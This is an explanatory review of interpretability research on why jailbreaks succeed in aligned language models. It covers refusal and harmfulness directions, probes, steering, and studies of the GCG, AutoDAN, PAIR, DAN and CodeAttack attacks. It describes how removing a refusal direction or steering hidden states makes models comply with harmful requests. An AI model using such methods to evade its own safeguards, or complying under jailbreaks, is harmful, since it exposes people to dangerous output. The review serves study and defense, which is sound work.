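# Why jailbreaks succeed in aligned language models: explanations from their hidden states

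## What can hidden states show about refusal?

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a safety-trained language model to comply with a harmful request it refuses when asked plainly. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Further training, called alignment, produces an aligned model, which helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after its release in 2022, and developers have been training against them since.

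Much of the research on jailbreaks involves sending a model prompts, reading its replies and reporting an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) counts as harmful compliance. This rate doesn't explain why a jailbreak works. A smaller body of work looks for the cause inside the model by comparing the numbers it computes on harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts. These researchers disagree about whether a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, or whether the model represents the harm as usual but doesn't refuse.

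### From the prompt to the first word of the reply

A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that several of these studies use, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

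Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update like this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention term adds information from other tokens, which gives h′(ℓ). The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then processes each token's state separately. Because each layer adds its output to the state, the state at layer 20 is the token's original vector plus what the first 20 layers added. This is also why an experimenter can add a vector partway through and let the remaining layers process the result.

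In these models, attention passes information to a token only from the tokens before it, so the hidden states of a request's first word contain no information about how the request ends. Only the final token can draw on the whole prompt. The model computes the first word of the reply using only the final token's hidden state in the last layer, so earlier tokens affect that word only through the information attention has carried forward from them.

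Chat models place the user's text inside a template, which adds a few fixed markers after the text to close the user's turn and open the model's. The end of the prompt can therefore mean either the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's text, or the last prompt token, which is the final token of the whole input, including the markers. Because the markers are the same for every request, any difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at the last prompt token must have come from earlier positions.

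The hidden states at that handover point vary in few independent ways. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured an effective count of 8 to 15 dimensions there in four open models. Within the text of the prompt, at the same layers, the count was above 33 in the three models compared. So the state from which the model computes the first word of its reply has lost most of the detail.

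### Finding a direction

A direction is a vector in hidden-state space along which some property, such as harmfulness, varies. The idea that properties correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, for instance, ran 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts through a model, averaged the hidden states of each group at one layer and one token position, and subtracted:

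v = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / (length of that difference)

Dividing by the length gives v a length of 1. A prompt's score is then the dot product of its hidden state with v, which measures how far the hidden state lies along that direction.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and that harmful prompts averaged (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 0), by its length gives v = (1, 0). Harmful prompts then score 4 on average and harmless ones 1. A new prompt with hidden state (2, 3) scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2, a third of the way from harmless to harmful. Its second number, 3, differs from the 1 in both averages but has no effect on the score. Jailbreaks tend to be longer and odder than plain requests, so they can differ from both groups in many ways that a single score does not measure.

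### Four tools and what each can prove

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. Keeping the top two lets a researcher plot states with thousands of dimensions on a page. If harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, the model's states for them differ, but not necessarily because of the harm. The largest variation may come from the prompts' topic, length or style. A property that strongly affects the reply may also account for little of the variation, so PCA is a good way to form a hypothesis but can't confirm it on its own.

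A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to test what information they carry. In the toy case, a probe with its threshold halfway between the averages, at 2.5, would label the new prompt harmless. High accuracy on prompts outside its training set shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may not use it. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, a probe detected moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training checkpoints tested. But swapping parts of the hidden state between matched requests showed that refusal depended on only a small part of that content, about as much as a single harm direction carries.

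A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason. If the harmful prompts in a dataset share certain words, the probe may have learned those words instead of harmfulness. To guard against this when building their harmfulness direction, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the wording intact. Another check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, its accuracy reflects the probe's flexibility. Complex probes are most prone to this problem, and the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that they may infer features the network never uses. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because a weak probe can miss it.

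The logit lens takes the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to the hidden state at a middle layer. Repeating this layer by layer shows roughly where an apology overtakes "Sure" as the most likely opening. Middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer, so the lens can garble or miss it. Like a probe, the lens recovers information from the hidden state without testing whether the model uses it.

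Only steering tests cause and effect. The experimenter adds a direction to the hidden states, or subtracts it, while the model runs:

new h = h + α·v

where α sets the strength. Adding 2v to the toy prompt moves it from (2, 3) to (4, 3) and gives it the score of an average harmful request. If a real model now refuses what it would have answered, the direction influences refusal.

Steering experiments need a control, because any large enough disturbance changes a model's behaviour. Ball and colleagues steered four models with a random vector, using jailbreaks that had already worked. This cut the average success rate from 100% to between 57% and 71%, in some cases because the replies broke off or no longer addressed the question. The vectors they were testing brought it below 14%, and only the difference between the two results counts as evidence for those vectors. Even a clean result shows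 only that a direction can control a behaviour, and other directions might control it too.

### One direction for refusal, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result from these methods in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-of-means directions between harmful and harmless requests at several layers and at the token positions after the user's text, then selected the direction that worked best in steering tests.

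Refusals open in stock ways, so the effect was measured by the log-odds that the first token of the reply is one typical of a refusal, where zero means even odds. Adding the selected direction on harmless requests raised the average above zero in all 13 models, so a refusal became the more likely opening. When the direction was removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, with little change on most tests of general ability.

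Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, which is causal evidence, and the result held in every model family they tried. It is less clear what the direction represents. They use "refusal direction" as a label for what the vector does and allow that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later researchers have separated a harmfulness direction, best read at the last instruction token, from the refusal direction at the last prompt token.

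Later work weakens the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, it found several directions that work independently of one another, as well as cones of up to five dimensions in which every vector controls refusal. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative coefficients. The paper also found that two directions at right angles can still interfere because later layers mix what was separate earlier, so geometry alone cannot establish that two mechanisms are distinct.

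In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Despite these differences, steering along any of the 11 had almost the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The directions differed in how they made the models refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context. Removing the safety direction made refusals on safety grounds collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues infer that those refusals depend partly on something other than the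 safety direction.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to control refusal of harmful requests in the models they tested. Later work does not overturn that result, but it does weaken the stronger claim that refusal involves nothing beyond that direction. How much control a direction gives also depends on the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), steering raised refusals sharply in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning can move the model toward or away from refusal, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt does not always determine the reply. This matters because most of the evidence comes from models that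 reply without reasoning first.

Alignment seems to create most of this mechanism. OLMo-3's developers also released its base model, so Reblitz-Richardson could compare the aligned model's refusal direction with its nearest equivalent before alignment. The cosine similarity was 0.155, which is above chance but low.

### The attacks, and the first explanations for them

Studies that examine jailbreaks through a model's hidden states mostly compare a handful of attack families. GCG adds an optimised string that looks like gibberish to the request. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable text, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and DAN gives the model a persona free of rules. DeepInception wraps the request in nested fiction, and CodeAttack disguises it as code.

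The most influential explanation of why such different jailbreaks work predates most of the research on hidden states. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring the first two into conflict with the third. For instance, once a reply has begun in a compliant tone, an abrupt refusal would be a very unlikely continuation, so pre-training makes the model less inclined to produce one.

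The other principle is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse requests in that format. Jailbreaks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They concluded that scale alone would not help, because a larger model still has conflicting objectives and gains more abilities that safety training may not cover.

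This evidence is all behavioural. When Wei and colleagues altered the part of a prompt that supposedly caused the failure, the effect weakened or vanished. This supports their account of which prompts work, but reveals little about what happens inside the model between prompt and reply. One guess is that under mismatched generalisation the model never recognises the harm, while under competing objectives it recognises the harm but another objective outweighs it. However, the two failures could in principle be indistinguishable from behaviour alone. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated these two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood.

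Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to explain jailbreaks through hidden states in *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models*. They linked refusal in eight chat models to "safety patterns" in the last token's activity. They found that weakening these patterns made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while strengthening them made jailbreaks less effective.

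## Do successful jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless?

A jailbreak might work by making the model's hidden states for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, so the model answers. Lin, He and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* by measuring how far the hidden states of jailbreak prompts move from those of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. Their results come from small open models of that time.

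### Measuring how far a prompt has moved

Lin and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless "anchor" prompts as their two reference points. The prompts came from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024). Zheng and colleagues designed the two sets to differ in little except harm. Every prompt is a "How to" question, and each harmful question has a harmless partner with the same verb. In one pair, the harmful question asks how to dispose of evidence after a crime, and the harmless one asks how to dispose of recycling. The two sets are also similar in length, averaging 14.0 tokens for the harmful questions and 13.8 for the harmless ones.

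For each anchor, Lin and colleagues recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last input token. They ran PCA on these 200 states and kept the top two components, giving a two-dimensional map where any other prompt can be placed. In Llama-2-7B, the map retains 50% of the variance among the anchors, and about 86% of that retained variance is between the two sets rather than within them. The map therefore mainly reflects harm, or something closely correlated with it.

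The acceptance direction points from the mean of the harmful anchors on this map to the mean of the harmless ones. A prompt's progress along it is easiest to read as a percentage of the distance between the two means. A prompt at 0% is level with the average harmful anchor, and a prompt at 100% is level with the average harmless one.

Lin and colleagues ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, and sorted the resulting prompts into successes and failures. A failure could be a refusal or a reply unrelated to the request.

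In Llama-2-7B the two centres are about 90.5 units apart. The plain requests average 5.5 units from the harmful centre, or 6% of the way across. Failed GCG prompts average 17.8 units (20%) and successful ones 45.0 units (50%). The table gives these percentages for every model and attack, with failures before the slash and successes after it.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
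| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 20% / 50% | 17% / 49% | 59% / 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 17% / 53% | 35% / 51% | 55% / 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 45% / 48% | 41% / 53% | 61% / 64% |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 49% / 52% | 23% / 45% | 57% / 55% |
| Vicuna-7B | 58% | −14% / 8% | none / 47% | 54% / 50% |

In the three Llama models, successful prompts lie farther along on average than failed ones for every attack. Some of these averages are based on very few prompts, since PAIR succeeded on only 6 of the 100 requests in each Llama 2 model and AutoDAN on only one in Llama-3-8B. The size of the gap also depends on when the attack stops. GCG normally stopped at its first success, and when Lin and colleagues let it run to the end, the gap on Llama-2-7B fell from 30 percentage points to 15.

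### Where the pattern breaks

Failed PAIR prompts in Llama-2-7B average 59% of the way to the harmless anchors, compared with 50% for successful GCG prompts. The order is the same in the other two Llama models. If closeness to the harmless anchors were enough to produce an answer, most of those PAIR prompts should have worked. Position separates success from failure within a method, but no single threshold does so across methods.

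PAIR rewrites the whole request, so one plausible reason is that some rewrites lost the harmful content and the judge counted the harmless replies as failures. Another is that the model still refuses prompts that register as less harmful. The *HARC* paper reports that PAIR prompts score low on harmfulness but still activate the refusal direction, a combination that a single axis from harmful to harmless can't represent.

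Gemma-7B fits the pattern less well, since its successful PAIR prompts sit slightly behind the failed ones. Its anchor sets also barely separate. Only 8% of the variance in its full hidden states lies between the two sets, compared with at least 43% in Llama-2-7B, which is a good reason to distrust the acceptance direction in Gemma. A lack of alignment doesn't explain the poor separation, although Lin and colleagues attribute it to Gemma being "not explicitly aligned" in training and cite its developers' report. That report, *Gemma* (2024), describes fine-tuning the chat version on example replies and then on human raters' preferences, with safety among the aims. Gemma also complied with fewer than 5% of plain AdvBench requests in Lin and colleagues' tests.

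Vicuna-7B, an open chat model built on Llama 2, is a harder case, and its distances appear only in the paper's appendix. Plain harmful requests already average 58%, yet the model complied with fewer than 4% of them. GCG worked on 99 of the 100 requests, even though its successful prompts average 8%, which is farther from the harmless centre than the requests they started from.

Poor separation doesn't obviously explain this. Zheng and colleagues tested the same Vicuna version on the same anchor questions and could largely separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones with a straight line. They classed Vicuna among the models without extensive safety training, so "not explicitly aligned" fits it better than Gemma. But Vicuna still refuses nearly all plain requests, and the acceptance direction doesn't track whatever produces those refusals. The wording of the prompts may be part of the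 problem, because the anchors are questions and the AdvBench requests are commands. If the direction in Vicuna partly reflects that difference, the plain requests could score as fairly harmless for reasons unrelated to harm.

### Does movement cause success?

The distances only correlate with success, so Lin and colleagues also tested causation by pushing prompts along the acceptance direction. With GCG, the pushed prompts succeeded more often on four of five models (62% instead of 26% on Llama-2-13B). With AutoDAN, they gained little or nothing on most models, and success fell from 60% to 46% on Gemma. This supports a causal role for the direction, at least for GCG. But a prompt's position along the direction isn't enough to make it succeed, because the pushed GCG prompts that failed on Llama-2-7B had an average position of 64%, well beyond where ordinary GCG prompts succeed.

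More recent evidence supports this. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model for benign purposes, such as producing output in a fixed data format, raised the risk of jailbreaks. The steering also moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a boundary fitted to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Steering can also change other things, so this doesn't show that the shift caused the higher risk.

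Gibberish in the prompts doesn't seem to explain the movement toward harmless requests. A filter for improbable text caught 99 of 100 GCG prompts and no AutoDAN prompts, yet in Llama-2-7B, successful prompts from both attacks sit about halfway between harmful and harmless requests.

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the jailbreak prompts before giving them to Llama-2-7B. GCG's successes fell from 40 in 100 to 1, and AutoDAN's from 11 to 1. They then compared hidden states before and after paraphrasing, using the prompts they had pushed along the acceptance direction. For GCG prompts that stopped working, the before-and-after difference made up 54% of the variance in the map's two dimensions and 12% in the remaining ones. They infer that paraphrasing keeps a prompt's general meaning but changes the model's representation of its harmfulness, and that this representation is only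 loosely tied to meaning. The AutoDAN prompts that stopped working don't support this, because the difference made up only 4% of the variance on the map and 13% in the other dimensions, which supposedly carry the rest of the meaning.

Jailbreaks also transferred poorly between models. Of 100 GCG prompts made for Llama-2-7B, none worked on Llama-2-13B, 8 worked on Vicuna and 30 worked on GPT-3.5. Pushing the prompts along Llama-2-7B's acceptance direction did not consistently improve transfer. Lin and colleagues conjecture that models represent harm differently depending on their architecture and training, so a prompt tuned to one model's direction doesn't match another's. The results fit this explanation, but ordinary GCG prompts also transferred poorly, so the failure may have little to do with the acceptance direction. A more direct test would compare where the same prompt falls in each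 model's hidden-state space.

### Close on a map, but still distinguishable

Even where the pattern holds, a typical successful GCG prompt lies midway between the harmful and harmless anchors. Similarly, in the plots in *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024), GCG and PAIR prompts form their own clusters in early layers and lie between the harmful and harmless clusters in deeper layers.

The map may also omit features that set jailbreaks apart from both anchor sets, because Lin and colleagues chose its two dimensions to fit the anchors. The choice of layer matters too. The model computes the first word of its reply directly from the last layer, so at that layer a prompt it is about to answer should resemble other prompts it answers, whether or not earlier layers represented the harm. It is therefore hard to tell from the last layer whether the model represents a jailbreak as harmless or is only about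 to answer it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts at layer 5 but mostly resemble harmful ones by layer 15.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, asked whether a classifier could pick out jailbreaks using far more of the hidden state. They used eight models: three base models, three instruction-tuned ones, a Llama model with its refusal behaviour removed, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each layer, they stacked the states of all prompts into a three-way array X, indexed by prompt, token position and hidden dimension, and approximated it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

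X ≈ Σ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ, for r = 1 to 20

Here aᵣ holds one number per prompt, bᵣ one per token position and cᵣ one per hidden dimension, and ∘ multiplies them into a full array. This reduces each prompt to 20 numbers, its entries in a₁ to a₂₀. A small classifier trained on those numbers separated jailbreak from benign prompts well in all eight models, often from the early layers onward.

Kadali and Papalexakis then used the classifier as a defence on the Llama model without refusals, skipping any layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. In testing, this blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Blocked jailbreaks include those where the output merely became incoherent.

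This shows that jailbreaks can leave clear traces in the hidden states, but not that the traces concern harm. The study compared jailbreaks with benign prompts and had no group of plain harmful requests. Most of its jailbreaks were personas and role-play, so the classifier may have learned that format. The classifier also worked on base models, which have had no training to refuse, and this is consistent with that explanation. The study left out GCG and PAIR, so it doesn't test Lin and colleagues' result directly. Results can also depend on the choice of benign prompts. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) found that its detector, which uses trends in the model's uncertainty, did worse when the benign prompts touched on safety topics. *TERM* (2026) found that two-dimensional plots of jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B changed depending on which benign prompts were included. No single region held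 all the attack families in any of the plots, and the paper treats such plots as illustrations, not as measurements of separability.

A fairer test trains a classifier on plain harmful and harmless requests and applies it to jailbreaks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) did this with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. The classifier still detected harmful requests that PAIR had rewritten, but it missed some from other attacks, such as those that nest a request inside an innocent-looking context. This suggests that, at least in these models, PAIR's rewriting leaves information about harm in the hidden states, though the test doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

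### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, propose a theory in which a jailbreak needs no disguise. They treat a prompt as a point X in a continuous space, made up of the vectors with which its tokens enter the model. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to X that moves the model toward answering without changing how it interprets the harm:

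R(X) = P(JᵀY)

Y is the direction in the final hidden state from refusing to answering. J describes how small input changes affect that state, so JᵀY is the input change that most rapidly increases the model's tendency to answer. P removes any part of JᵀY that would change the model's interpretation of the harm.

Suppose an input consisted of two numbers, and only the first affected how harmful the request seems to the model. If the tendency to answer rises fastest along (−3, 4), setting the first number to zero gives (0, 4), a refusal-escape direction. If it rises fastest along (−3, 0), the same step gives (0, 0), so a small change can produce an answer only by making the request seem less harmful. Lin and colleagues' account is about changes in the first number, and Chen and colleagues' is about changes in the second.

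Chen and colleagues prove that R(X) is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network:

R = S_norm + S_attention + S_MLP + S_residual + S_terminal

The first four contributions come from operations inside the layers: rescaling the hidden states (normalisation), attention, the MLPs, and adding each layer's output to its input. Each can make the link between harm and refusal depend on features of the input unrelated to harm. The terminal contribution comes from the end of the network and is the part of the choice between refusing and answering that the model's interpretation of the harm doesn't account for.

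The claimed trade-off between safety and usefulness arises from removing these directions completely. The normalisation, residual and terminal sources vanish only under strict conditions, so attention and the MLPs, which also produce the model's replies to harmless requests, would have to cancel them around harmful inputs. The proof assumes that all the functions involved are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If two such functions agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region around it. Perfect cancellation near harmful inputs would therefore determine what attention and the MLPs do near harmless ones. If good replies there require anything different, no setting of the model's parameters can achieve both.

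The theorem assumes that the two demands differ, which Chen and colleagues don't prove for any real model. It also covers only exact elimination. As they acknowledge, the proof doesn't rule out shrinking these directions until they no longer matter, because a smooth function can be close to zero in one region and large in another.

They tested five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families against five attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of a refused request and a successful jailbreak, and traced a straight line from the request to the jailbreak in input space. At four points on each line, they measured how much of the shift toward answering was along the refusal-escape direction. The share was close to 100% across models and attacks, and the terminal source contributed most consistently.

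This is weaker support than it seems, because the experiments had no independent measure of how the model interprets harm. Chen and colleagues assumed that the refusal of a plain request depends only on harm, and they used the single input direction that most affects that refusal to represent everything related to harm. A share near 100% means only that this one direction accounts for little of the shift. The jailbreak could still change how the model interprets the harm in ways this direction doesn't capture. Chen and colleagues also examined only successful jailbreaks, leaving comparisons with failed attempts and harmless rewrites to future work.

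## Can a model recognise the harm and still comply?

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, a jailbreak doesn't have to disguise the harm. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early case that models can do this in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They describe refusal in three stages. Early layers register that a request is harmful, middle layers link this to a negative reaction, and late layers turn the reaction into the opening words of a refusal. In their account, jailbreaks leave the first stage intact and break its link to the second.

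### What the early layers register

Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests from three public test sets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write normal ones. They ran both kinds through base and aligned models from five families and trained two simple probes on the final token's hidden state at every layer. On the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, the probes did little better than chance. After one layer their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few more it passed 95%. The probes did about as well on base models as on aligned ones, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish harmful requests during pre-training.

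The chat template gives every prompt the same final token, so the embeddings of that token are identical and no probe can separate them. The probes' failure on the embeddings is therefore little evidence that they can't overfit, though Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign of this.

A more serious problem is that the high accuracy in later layers may not carry over to other datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained similar probes, mainly on the last layer, and got over 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets, but the probes failed on other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on the kind of prompts it was trained on, but flagged only 41.7% of AdvBench requests as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without access to hidden states, mostly scored above 95% on the original datasets.

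Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same sentence structure. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased those harmless requests, the figure rose to 96%. Probes also mislabelled 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a Python process. These probes had learned much of their distinction from the way requests in harmful datasets are phrased.

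This makes Zhou and colleagues' 95% result weak evidence that models represent harm, although they may still do so, because the harmful and normal prompts came from different sources. The match between base and aligned models doesn't strengthen the evidence, since both process the same phrasing.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models still recognise harm in their early layers when given a jailbreak. They trained two probes to sort prompts into three classes: normal, plainly harmful and jailbreak. The jailbreaks came from GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception. By layer 5, both probes were at least 97% accurate in all ten models, and Zhou and colleagues infer that jailbreaks are unlikely to deceive the model about harm. But because jailbreaks were a separate class, the probes may have learned to detect the format of jailbreaks, as Kadali and Papalexakis's classifier may have. The probes could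 be just as accurate on a model that represented every jailbreak as harmless, as long as something else distinguished the jailbreaks from ordinary harmless prompts.

### From harm to the opening of a reply

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the middle layers' hidden states into words. In the 32-layer chat version of Llama-2-7B, normal requests decode to positive words and harmful requests to negative ones from about layer 16 to layer 24. The later layers turn these words into the opening of an answer or a refusal. In the base model, both kinds of request decode to neutral words such as "answer", which fits the view that alignment adds a link from harm to refusal. Zhou and colleagues call the middle-layer words emotions, though a word like "Sure" may just be an early candidate for the first word of the reply.

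They measured how uniform this pattern is with a score they call top-k intermediate consistency:

C = (1/k) Σ f(t)/N, summed over the k most frequent tokens t

N is the number of prompts, and f(t) is the number of prompts for which token t is among the lens's k highest-scoring tokens at that layer. Suppose k is 2 and there are ten prompts. If the two most common tokens appear in the top two for nine and five prompts, C is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. A score of 1 means that every prompt produces the same top k tokens.

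Zhou and colleagues set k to 5, ran plain harmful requests through seven aligned models and averaged the consistency score over eight middle layers. Jailbreaks succeeded 1% of the time on Llama-2-13B, which scored 0.81, and 65% of the time on Vicuna-7B, which scored 0.25. Across the seven models, the correlation between consistency and jailbreak success was −0.81.

That correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between the Llama models and the rest. The three Llama models have the highest consistency, and jailbreaks succeeded on them less than 5% of the time. The four Vicuna and Mistral models have lower consistency and jailbreak success rates of 48% to 73%, but within this group the more consistent models weren't jailbroken less often. Llama's more extensive safety training could explain both its higher consistency and its lower jailbreak success rate, without one causing the other.

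Jailbreaks weaken the middle-layer pattern. In Vicuna-7B, the lens shows words such as "Sure" and "Step" where negative words normally appear, and in one Mistral model it shows a mixture of both. In models with stronger safeguards, the disturbance is sometimes small enough that refusal becomes dominant again in later layers.

Zhou and colleagues also intervened on a middle layer, which raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B but only from 0% to under 2% in the two Llama 2 models. The small effect on Llama 2 is hard to reconcile with their account, because those models have the most consistent middle-layer pattern. The intervention also replaced any information about harm that the hidden state contained, so it can't show that jailbreaks break the link while leaving recognition in place.

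### Harm at one token, refusal at the next

Aligned models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may be detecting harmfulness, the coming refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two using harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused, all without jailbreaks. They measured whether each request's hidden state was closer to those of correctly refused harmful requests or correctly accepted harmless ones.

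*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a model's hidden states grouped requests differently depending on the token. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last prompt token, requests were grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse them. Among these and the neighbouring positions, only the last instruction token grouped requests by harm in every model tested.

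Zhao and colleagues note that grouping alone can't rule out another explanation. The last prompt token might also represent harm but understate it, leading the model to accept a harmful request. They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last prompt token. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering couldn't show that they do different things.

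Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion test to separate them. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A sign of harm should now produce an agreeable word, and a tendency to refuse should produce a negative one. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make a cake:

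- Without steering, the model answers "No".
- With the harmfulness direction added, it answers "Certainly".
- With the refusal direction added, it still answers "No".

For a harmful request, the model answers "Certainly" without steering. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

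One reader objected that "refusal" in this test means only the word "No". A model that says "No" has answered the question instead of declining to answer it, so the test might undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, which is to promote words with a refusing sense. Those words vary with the context. The researchers left open whether models represent the broader idea of declining to answer.

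The objection is stronger against the label "refusal direction" than against the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction. The harmfulness direction produces refusals after an ordinary request and "Certainly" after the inverted question, so it can't simply promote refusing words or agreeable ones. A change in how the model represents the harm explains both results.

Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts at both tokens. Refusal scores were low for all categories of jailbreak, while harmfulness scores stayed high for some. In their conference slides, they describe jailbreak prompts in general as ones the model internally identifies as harmful, but the results support this only for some methods.

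Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. Unlike the three-way probe, it has no separate class for jailbreaks. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, they report 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe prompts. So Qwen2's hidden states were closer to the harmful group for three quarters of these prompts, even though the model had complied, and closer to the harmless group for the rest. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged, which is further evidence that a model can stop refusing such requests while still recognising them as harmful.

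### Recognition that returns during the reply

In July 2026, Chua and colleagues used the same two directions to map three kinds of successful jailbreak. They also tracked these jailbreaks into the reply, using new harmfulness and refusal directions computed from its first 32 tokens. The table shows the pattern at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts | Harmfulness at the last instruction token | Refusal at the last prompt token | Both directions during the reply |
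|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | high | high | high |
| DAN (persona) | high | low | high |
| PAIR (rewriting) | below harmless prompts | high | high |
| CodeAttack (code) | low | low | weaker |

The DAN jailbreak is the clearest case of a model representing the harm and still complying. The model doesn't represent PAIR and CodeAttack prompts as harmful before it replies, but with PAIR the harmfulness signal appears once it has begun to produce harmful text. Chua and colleagues argue that by then it is too late for the model to change course. However, they plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, so their plot shows that the signal appears at some point in the reply but doesn't show whether it lasts.

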